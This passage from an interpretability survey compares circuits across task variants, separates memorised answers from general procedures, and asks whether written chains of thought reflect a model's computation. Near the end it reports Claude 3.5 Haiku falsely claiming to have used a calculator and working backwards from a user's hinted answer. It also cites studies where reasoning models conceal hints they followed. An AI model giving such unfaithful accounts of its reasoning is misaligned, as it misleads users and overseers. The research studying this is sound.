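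It is less clear how well circuit similarity predicts accuracy in general. Sun compares the families with a chart of accuracy, which doesn't show how strongly similarity and accuracy are related across all pairs of subtasks. In two of the families, accuracy falls smoothly as the numbers get longer. An exponential curve fits this decline almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), but it has three adjustable constants and only eight points to fit in each family.

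### Brackets and written steps

Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions built from True, False and operators such as "not". Adding brackets to an expression whose only operator is "not" never changes its value. Yet phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without brackets. When Sun added them, the model's accuracy fell by 40% and it tended to reverse its answer.

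Brackets can matter once an expression also contains "and". For example, "not (False and False)" is true, but "not False and False" is false. Here too phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without brackets, but its accuracy stayed about the same. The results were similar with "or" added. Sun therefore judges a change of circuit by whether the task requires it, rather than treating more stability as always better. This is sensible, but researchers must already know which changes ought to matter.

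The last experiment used true-or-false statements about sports, such as whether a footballer "scored a touchdown". Asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason in writing before answering raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. The task had no obvious subtasks to compare, so Sun split the questions into five random groups. As Sun acknowledges, the score therefore measures how much the circuit varies between samples of the same task. Written reasoning also gives the method many more tokens to average over, which could make the estimate more stable even if the model's reasoning were no more consistent.

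### How much overlap is a lot

The circuit found for a task varies with the data sample, so comparing circuits across variants of the task requires a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports baselines for models that rate text. When the researchers reworded the instruction for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the new circuit shared 74.9% of its edges with the original. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did.

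Other studies find larger changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different sentence templates of the same task. It concludes that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because there are effectively unlimited templates. These models are far smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, which might explain part of the disagreement, but the tasks and methods differ too.

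The result also depends on the size of the parts that make up a circuit, so a researcher could conclude that the same model uses one mechanism for nearly everything or a new one for every example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models. When circuits were built from attention heads and whole MLPs, 88.6% of a typical example's circuit consisted of parts common to at least half of the examples. But the circuits of two different tasks also overlapped by 56% on average, and removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. When circuits were built from single neurons, the typical shared portion was only 3.9%.

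A more direct test is to find a circuit on one variant and check whether it reproduces the model's behaviour on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on 136 pairs of variants, across four tasks and three models, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant. Only one circuit did so in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. When only one does, one circuit may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap.

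In one task, the model is told which object is in which box and then answers a question about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Counting shared edges would often have failed to reveal such differences, because the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit also worked on the other's variant and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did.

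Searching for one circuit on a mix of task variants can hide the model's use of different mechanisms, because the combined circuit can still have high faithfulness across the mix. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of sums and box questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Nearly all the combined circuit's edges were also in at least one of the circuits found separately for each variant.

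### The same heads with more to sort out

The sentence about Mary and John shows how a circuit can keep the same components and still behave differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence with "Mary". According to the usual description, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

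In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote variants on which this algorithm should fail. One inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives something away, so that both names appear twice. A second mentions Mary three times. GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" in both. The table shows the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

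| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on that variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit appears more robust than the full model only because of how it was isolated. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit, including the links that carry the signal that Mary is repeated. Only the signal that John is repeated remained, so the heads suppressed John. In the full model, some of these heads attend about equally to the repeated Mary and the repeated John.

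When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the variants, they found all 26 original components again. The only additions were 10 edges for each extra mention of Mary, so the edge overlap was 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. One head gave most of its attention to whichever name came first, and the model did better when that name was Mary.

The model still uses the same components, and its answers stay right on average. But the mechanism isn't the simple rule that researchers had described, and the odds in favour of "Mary" fall from about 33 to 1 in the original sentence to about 3 to 1 with three mentions. Counting only correct answers or shared components would have missed most of this decline.

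Even when two variants use the same components, those components may work differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the same task, a new template can change how a component performs its role even though the model still uses it. Sun's measure could make the opposite mistake, treating two sets of edges as different mechanisms when they carry out the same algorithm. Sun defends counting them as different by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex and should generalise less well. That may be a reason to prefer models without duplicates, but it doesn't show that a particular duplicate is brittle.

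### Heads that look in the wrong place

In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined failures on longer inputs. They wrote five tasks, including addition and string reversal, along with a program that lists which earlier tokens a correct procedure needs at each step. They then compared this list with the tokens the model attends to.

After training on strings of up to 10 characters, Llama-3.2-1B reversed 95.8% of new strings of that length but only 53.8% of strings with 11 to 50 characters. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 21.8%. One head attended to the right character on short strings. As the strings got longer, its attention stayed concentrated but jumped to a distant, irrelevant character.

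To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers selected the heads that attended most to the right tokens on short inputs and increased their attention to the right tokens on long ones. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points. For string reversal, however, directing a head's attention to the right character nearly supplies the answer. The intervention is good evidence that copying still works at new lengths and that the model fails to find the right position. Spiegel and colleagues suspect the cause is how the model encodes distances between tokens, which it learned only for short ranges, but they did not test this directly.

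They also acknowledge that a model can attend to irrelevant tokens without harm, as long as these don't change the result much. Attending to them is therefore weak evidence of a brittle strategy, much weaker than ignoring a necessary token.

### Tracing failures after a rewording

Most of these comparisons use artificial tasks, but Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied the internals of models that fail on reworded school math problems. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K, each containing an original problem and a variant with either the names or the number format changed (for example, "$5" to "5 dollars"). A flip is a pair in which the model answers the original correctly and the variant incorrectly.

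| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Failures that patching corrected | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The models always picked the most probable token, so each version got a single attempt. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the prompt can change which one is picked and alter the rest of the solution. If rewording only gave the model a fresh attempt, with a chance p of success each time, it would flip p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%. The rates for new names are roughly within this limit, so they may not reflect any loss of accuracy. The rates for number formats are well above it and need another explanation. Brittle reasoning could contribute, as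 could an answer checker that rejects "20 dollars" when it expects "20".

For 60 flips per model, the researchers replaced the vectors at the differing tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer became correct. Based on the results, they call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled.

The evidence for these categories is thin. Each contains only one model, so the labels can't be separated from the other differences among the three models. The "distributed" and "entangled" categories are distinguished by whether switching off attention or MLPs corrects more failures. Switching off attention corrects more in Mistral (27 to 21) and switching off MLPs corrects more in Qwen (29 to 24), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

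The patching result for Qwen is also puzzling. If two versions of a problem line up token by token, replacing all the changed tokens in the first layer almost recreates the original problem. The model had solved the original, so many failures should be recoverable in any model. But the versions may not have lined up, because "$5" and "5 dollars" can differ in the order and number of tokens, and the models split text differently. Tokenization might therefore explain some of the contrast between the models.

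Han and colleagues tested the categories by trying to repair the failures, either by retraining a few layers or by adding a correction vector to the model's activations. Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as they had predicted, but with only three models, a random guess would be right one time in three. The more important finding is that locating a failure is much easier than fixing it. In Llama, the figure was 72% for patching but 12% for repair, because patching uses vectors from a successful run on the same problem and a repair has to work without them.

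They also measured the share of layer-to-layer steps in which the difference between the two versions grows. This share was higher for flips in all three models, but it distinguished flips from stable pairs only modestly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama, and 0.560 in Qwen. Computing it also requires both versions of the problem.

### Vectors that become more concentrated

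In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose using the sparsity of the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer, as a sign of trouble that doesn't require finding a circuit. One of their measures of sparsity is the share of the vector's squared length in its largest entries. For (3, 1, 1, 1), the largest quarter of the entries holds 9/12, or 75%, while for (2, 2, 2, 2) it holds 25%.

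Sparsity increased with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer texts, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned. The trend is clear across thousands of questions but noisy for individual questions. To study how it arises, Jin and colleagues trained networks on invented facts. In the largest network, which had 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of entries held 29.6% of the squared length for memorised facts (81% accuracy) and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations (38% accuracy). The smaller networks showed no clear trend.

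The researchers suggest that models develop broader representations for inputs they have mastered. If so, sparsity indicates how familiar an input is, not which mechanism handles it. A model that applies a shortcut to familiar questions could have the same dense vectors as one that applies a general procedure.

### Four possible results

Comparing both the circuit and the answer across two variants can give four results, and each has at least two explanations.

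| | Answer stays right | Answer becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same circuit | A general procedure, or a shortcut that also works on the variant | A shortcut outside its range, or a sound procedure working on misread input |
| Changed circuit | A justified switch of method, or separate rules that cover both versions | A switch to a worse method, or no working method for the variant |

A stable circuit can still be brittle, because a model can apply the same shortcut everywhere. In the triangle problem, a solver that always assumed line BC touches the circle would use one circuit for every triangle and get most of them wrong. But wrong answers from a stable circuit don't prove that the procedure is bad, since Spiegel and colleagues' models failed on long strings even though the copying step still worked.

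A robust mechanism doesn't have to be stable across variants either. A solver that checks this assumption before relying on it uses different methods for different triangles and still solves them correctly. Penalising it for instability would favour the solver that never checks.

The careful solver should switch methods when a new side length stops BC from touching the circle, but not when the points are renamed or all the sides are doubled. If renaming the points changes a model's circuit more than the circuit varies between two samples of the same variant, the model is responding to something irrelevant, even if its answer is still correct. If the circuit doesn't change and the answer stays right, researchers still need to test the model on a variant where the suspected shortcut would fail.

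## Separating memorised answers from general procedures

Changing a side length in the triangle problem would expose a model that had memorised the answer. Researchers have also looked for memorisation in models' weights, activations and training data, and watched it develop during training.

### Weights that few examples use

Merullo and his co-authors rank parts of a model's weights by how widely its training data depends on them. Their method, in Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's error rises when somebody nudges the weights. Once training has levelled off, a nudge of size t in direction d gives

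L(θ + t·d) ≈ L(θ) + ½ t² · dᵀHd

where θ stands for the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and dᵀHd is the curvature in direction d.

Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature of the loss, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Averaging the curvature over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 1,000 examples use one direction in weight space, which has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is 1. A second direction only helps to recite one passage, and has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999 examples. Its average is 0.1, so it looks flatter than the first.

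H is too large to compute, so the researchers approximate it for one weight matrix W at a time. Over about 20 million tokens, they record each vector a that enters W and the gradient g of the loss at its output, and compute

A = average of aaᵀ
G = average of ggᵀ

Each eigenvector v of A, with eigenvalue μ, is an input direction, and μ is large if the inputs vary a lot along it. Each eigenvector u of G, with eigenvalue λ, is an output direction, and λ is large if the loss is sensitive to it. Each pair (u, v) defines one piece of W, with an estimated curvature of λμ. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest estimated curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

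They applied this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. Before the edit, it recited 99.9% of a test set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
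| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

An experiment with images shows more directly that the edit can uncover a general procedure. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorising. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of those photographs and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. The classifier could already recognise most of these photographs, but the memorised labels had been overriding that ability.

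The fall in mathematics performance is harder to interpret. In one school problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or calculates them with a precise mechanism that little else uses. A rotation mechanism for addition could also have low curvature, because most text contains no sums. Low curvature therefore shows that predicting the sampled text rarely depends on a direction, but not that the direction stores an answer. The results for facts are consistent with this. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly fell, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

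A second example, presented as improved reasoning, is less encouraging. The original model evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as True, while the edited model correctly answered False. But the edited model still wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. It reached the right answer only because it then combined this result with "and False", which makes any expression false.

Removing recitation also doesn't require measuring curvature. A simpler edit, which keeps the largest components of the weight matrices, did about as well as the curvature-based edit in the 7-billion-parameter model, but it left more memorised quotations intact in the 1-billion-parameter model.

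### A direction between recall and reasoning

Editing weights changes how a model handles every question. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that varies from question to question. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, just before the model answers, and computed

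r = (mean vector for reasoning questions) − (mean vector for recall questions)

A reasoning question might ask for (5 + 2) * 3, and a recall question for the capital of the USA. Adding αr to a model's vectors at one layer steers the model. A positive α moves the vectors towards those of the reasoning questions, and a negative α moves them towards those of the recall questions.

With α tuned on separate questions, steering Llama-3-8B towards reasoning raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Steering it in the opposite direction raised accuracy on the recall part of MMLU-Pro from 41.1% to 48.3%. In Mistral-7B, the effect on reasoning was much smaller, about one percentage point on both sets.

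The test most relevant to robustness compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, a set of variants built from it. Steering away from reasoning hurt all four models more on the variants, and steering slightly in that direction improved GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answer it from memory. That is plausible, but Długosz and colleagues found that GSM-Symbolic contains larger numbers, and any disturbance might do more damage to harder arithmetic. Repeating the test on variants with numbers the same size as those in GSM8K would help to separate the two explanations.

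The direction's construction also doesn't fully justify its name. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question by how much reasoning it seemed to need, but the researchers assigned other datasets to one group as a whole. They put all of GSM8K under reasoning, so a GSM8K problem counts as a reasoning question even if the model has memorised its answer. The direction therefore separates kinds of question, and could encode whether a question needs a calculation or how long its answer is expected to be. It separates the groups across subjects, languages and answer formats, so it is unlikely to depend only on wording, but these other explanations remain possible.

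A better test would keep the problem the same. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the answers to certain problems and another on the method, then check whether the same problem has a different position along r in each copy. They would need to find r again in each copy, or at least check that it hadn't changed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of input, but investigates whether that direction stays the same after training.

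### Which documents an answer depends on

If a model recites an answer, documents that contain the answer should have contributed a lot to it. The exact test is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely, which is far too expensive for a large model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate the result with influence functions:

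influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and H is again the curvature matrix. The factor −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if x counted for more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. For example, if a model with one weight has ∇L = −0.4, H = 2 and ∇f = 0.5, the weight shifts by 0.2 and the log-probability rises by 0.1 per unit of extra emphasis on x.

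"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, slopes or linear equations. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

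The documents that most influenced answers to mathematics questions often showed a method. For questions about the slope between two points, code or a formula for slopes appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, although the layout of the written steps explained some of this correlation. The pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

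These results are good evidence against the recall of whole solutions, but the 5 million documents are only a sample, and influential documents containing the answers may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents containing them did not rank highly.

The evidence is weaker for those individual steps. A fact such as 7 − 4 = 3 appears in so many documents that removing any one of them would hardly matter, even if the model had memorised the fact. The analysis also leaves out the attention weights and the later fine-tuning.

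### Learning the rule while memorising the answers

Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ava is the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says "We are of different kinds", then Ava is the knave and Ben the knight, so a stored answer to the first puzzle is wrong for the second.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, generated such puzzles for two to eight people and fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on them. They measure memorisation by how many solved puzzles the model fails after a small change:

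memorisation score = (number solved − number solved both before and after the change) / total

As with the reworded school problems, chance alone could produce a score of up to 25%. But the score on eight-person training puzzles was about 50%, too high to be explained by chance alone.

The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles paired only with their answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too.

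During training, the memorisation score rose, but the share of solved puzzles answered wrongly after a change fell. An invented example shows how both can happen. Early on, a model solves 20 of 100 puzzles and fails 16 of those 20 after a change, so the share is 80% and the score is 16%. Later it solves all 100 and fails 50 after a change, so both are 50%. The model has memorised more answers, but the number of puzzles it solves both before and after the change has also risen, from 4 to 50.

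In another experiment, every training answer assigned the wrong role to at least one person. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, which it couldn't have done by memorising those answers. It may have learned from the roles that were still correct. GPT-4o-mini improved only when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

Xie and colleagues also probed Llama3-8B for the rule. In the middle layers, a classifier could separate true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. However, they trained and tested it on the same 400 statements. With 4,096 numbers per activation vector, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels for that many examples. Accuracy was much lower for the model before fine-tuning, and that comparison is more informative than the near-perfect figure.

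### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker's verdict with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, still became more accurate on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They report a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct ones.

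Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the gains must have come from something the model already had. One possible explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that it had memorised leaked answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked answers, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

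Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on clipping, which the training algorithm uses to keep each update small. They argue that clipping favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can benefit. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

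Leaked training questions can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens had sharply different results with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. Neither version contained a real question whose answer the model could recall. Some of Qwen's reported gain may also depend on how researchers measured its starting accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and official or standardised results.

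Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced how training with wrong rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training, the model's probability for the MATH-500 answers rose, but its probability for the full text of the questions and answers fell. In Llama, both probabilities fell. Patching suggested that Qwen begins to retrieve a stored answer in the MLPs of layers 18 to 20.

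To test this, the researchers restored the weights of certain MLPs to their values before the training. They used questions that the model answered wrongly before the training and correctly after it, which they treat as leaked.

| MLPs restored | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Original model, for comparison | 78% | 50% |

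The researchers regard LiveMathBench as free of leaks, and accuracy on it stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored. Layers 18 to 20 therefore matter for the gains on the two older benchmarks, but they aren't enough by themselves. With the new weights kept only in those layers, the model scored 42% on MinervaMath, lower than the original model did.

The 78% in the last row is a problem for the interpretation. The researchers selected these questions because the original model got them wrong, yet it got most of them right in this test. It may solve many of them on some attempts or under some settings without having stored the answers. The comparison also doesn't show that the model reasons its way through the "stable" questions that the researchers contrast with the leaked ones, since it may have memorised some of the stable questions too.

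Yan and colleagues then built an audit that intervenes only on questions flagged as suspicious. A probe at layer 19 flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, but none of 130 questions from AIME-2025 and LiveMathBench. Halving the activity of 50 neurons on the flagged questions made 19 correct answers wrong, which is reasonable evidence that those answers depended on the suspected pathway. The other 60 stayed correct, either because the model also stores the answer elsewhere or because it can work it out.

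### Memorised parts of a general procedure

Multiplying 34 by 7 on paper combines a general procedure with two memorised products, 4 × 7 = 28 and 3 × 7 = 21. Language models may also combine memorised answers with general procedures.

Merullo and colleagues find that arithmetic resembles recitation, while Ruis and colleagues find that mathematical answers draw on documents about methods. The two studies examined different models, but they could be describing different parts of the same solution. Merullo and colleagues' weight edit made the model get the sum wrong in a word problem about sheep but left its plan for solving the problem intact. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which are better at detecting where a plan came from than at detecting a memorised sum that appears throughout the training data.

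Researchers can tell a stored answer from a stored part of a procedure by disabling the component that holds it and testing the model on related problems. If the component stores only the answer to 34 × 7, the model should still solve 35 × 7. If it stores 3 × 7 = 21 for use in column multiplication, the model should fail on 34 × 7, 35 × 7 and 132 × 7, but still solve 34 × 6.

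## Whether written reasoning shows the mechanism

The most capable language models solve hard problems by writing long chains of thought, but a chain that sets out a general method doesn't prove that the model used it. The text could be the whole computation, one part of it, or an account that the model writes once it has the answer. Similarly, a pupil who writes out 34 × 7 in columns may be calculating line by line, or may already know that the answer is 238 and be adding the working for the teacher.

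*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written chain of reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer without going through the chain, though the chain may still look plausible. A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The written working of the pupil who already knew the answer was 238 is sufficient but not necessary.

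Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text doesn't show how the model computed each step. A model that writes "36 + 59 = 95" and uses the 95 in later steps has made that sum part of its computation, but the text doesn't show whether it found 95 by carrying digits or by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit.

### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three chains of thought written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each, the model had to find an intermediate value to solve the problem.

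| Value needed | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct root | Features that compute the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A value, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| cos(23423), with a user's suggestion that the final answer is 4 | 0.8 | A path from the suggested 4, divided by 5, to 0.8 |

The second chain is untrue because the model has no calculator. The third is harder to catch. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from the user's 4 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. In radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked the step would have found little wrong with it.

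Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. The researchers also varied the user's suggestion. A model that works backwards from the suggestion should write 0.6 if the user suggests 3, for example. In the cosine problem, the chain consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square root problem, the model always took the root of 64 to be 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This second test needs no access to the model's internals, although the graph showed what to vary.

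The evidence that the model invented the value is weaker, because the graphs are incomplete and could omit a calculation. The model might, for instance, favour digits common in cosines. Lindsey and colleagues also chose artificial prompts and had a clear guess about what they would find. The graphs can't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

### How often chains leave out what mattered

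Larger studies plant a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows it also mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mention such hints less than 20% of the time. Figures are higher on other measures: *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. It also cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stays about the same.

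These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary mathematics, because a planted hint offers an easy route to the answer that most problems lack. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness about hints is narrower than faithfulness in general. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, but models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Chains are therefore more informative on olympiad problems than on two-digit sums. But a hard problem doesn't guarantee a faithful chain. The cosine was too hard for Claude, and writing more steps didn't help because the model couldn't carry them out.

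### Which sentences change the answer

A chain of thought may contain over a hundred sentences, most of which may hardly matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that matter, mainly in the chains of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 10 competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each.

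Their main method is resampling. They cut the chain just before a sentence S and let the model continue from there 100 times. They do the same with S left in place, and compare the final answers:

importance of S = KL(answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays)

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical. The comparison leaves out continuations that begin with a sentence close in meaning to S. In an invented example, the model answers 19 in 80% of runs and 20 in the rest when S stays, but 19 in 30% and 20 in the rest when another sentence replaces S. The importance of S is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

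Calculations matter most when measured by an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about an earlier step matter most. The two results are compatible because a model that has chosen a plan will usually write the necessary calculation even if someone deletes its first attempt.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first uses a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. This works only if the leading digit is 8 or higher. A leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. The model's chance of a correct answer rises sharply at sentence 13, where it plans to convert the number to decimal. It gets 419,430 and calculates that this takes 19 bits, which conflicts with 20. It then rechecks its arithmetic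 and explains that leading zeros don't count. The shortcut is a brittle strategy because it fails for 66666 but would have given the right answer for 96666.

To trace links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later one. Blocking the sentence that begins the recheck of the model's figure of 20 affected the later sentences that identify and resolve the conflict. Across all the chains, though, this measure agreed only loosely with resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). Some disagreement is natural, because blocking attention isolates direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking also puts the model in a state that doesn't normally occur, as the researchers acknowledge.

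"Thought Anchors" found "receiver heads", attention heads that attend mostly to a few earlier sentences, typically ones that express plans, doubts or checks. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. This supports the idea that the model uses those sentences, although a sentence's position in the chain of thought also affects how much attention it gets.

### Editing the reasoning midway

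If a model relies on its chain of thought, damaging the chain should make its answers worse. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this in nine open models. They cut correct chains at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of their length, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue. Some changes were meant to be harmless, such as a paraphrase or a step written by another model. Others inserted random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. Adversarial changes added a wrong step, a false fact or the start of an unrelated chain.

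In one example, the problem is to find a two-digit number for which putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the number. The answer is 64, since 9 × 64 = 576 and 576 − 12 = 564. The inserted false statement is that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front.

The models, especially the larger ones, usually recovered, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and noise could make the remaining chain more than three times as long. But the test included only problems that every model had solved, so recovery may be rarer on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

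Recovery is also ambiguous evidence about the mechanism. A model may read the false fact, test it against the problem and reject it, in which case it is using the written reasoning to reach its answer. Or it may already have the answer from elsewhere and ignore the damaged text.

Paraphrasing the chains of thought lowered accuracy, although it was meant to be harmless. Von Recum and colleagues point out that it removed expressions of doubt, which seem to prompt the model to check itself. It also shortened the chains, so the model ran fewer forward passes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore gives most weight to experiments that change the text while holding the amount of computation constant. Comparing paraphrases of equal length, with and without the expressions of doubt, would separate the two explanations.

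### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) raise a more basic objection to such edits in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They argue that a model may detect the edit and switch to a different mechanism, so that the experiment measures something that doesn't happen in normal runs.

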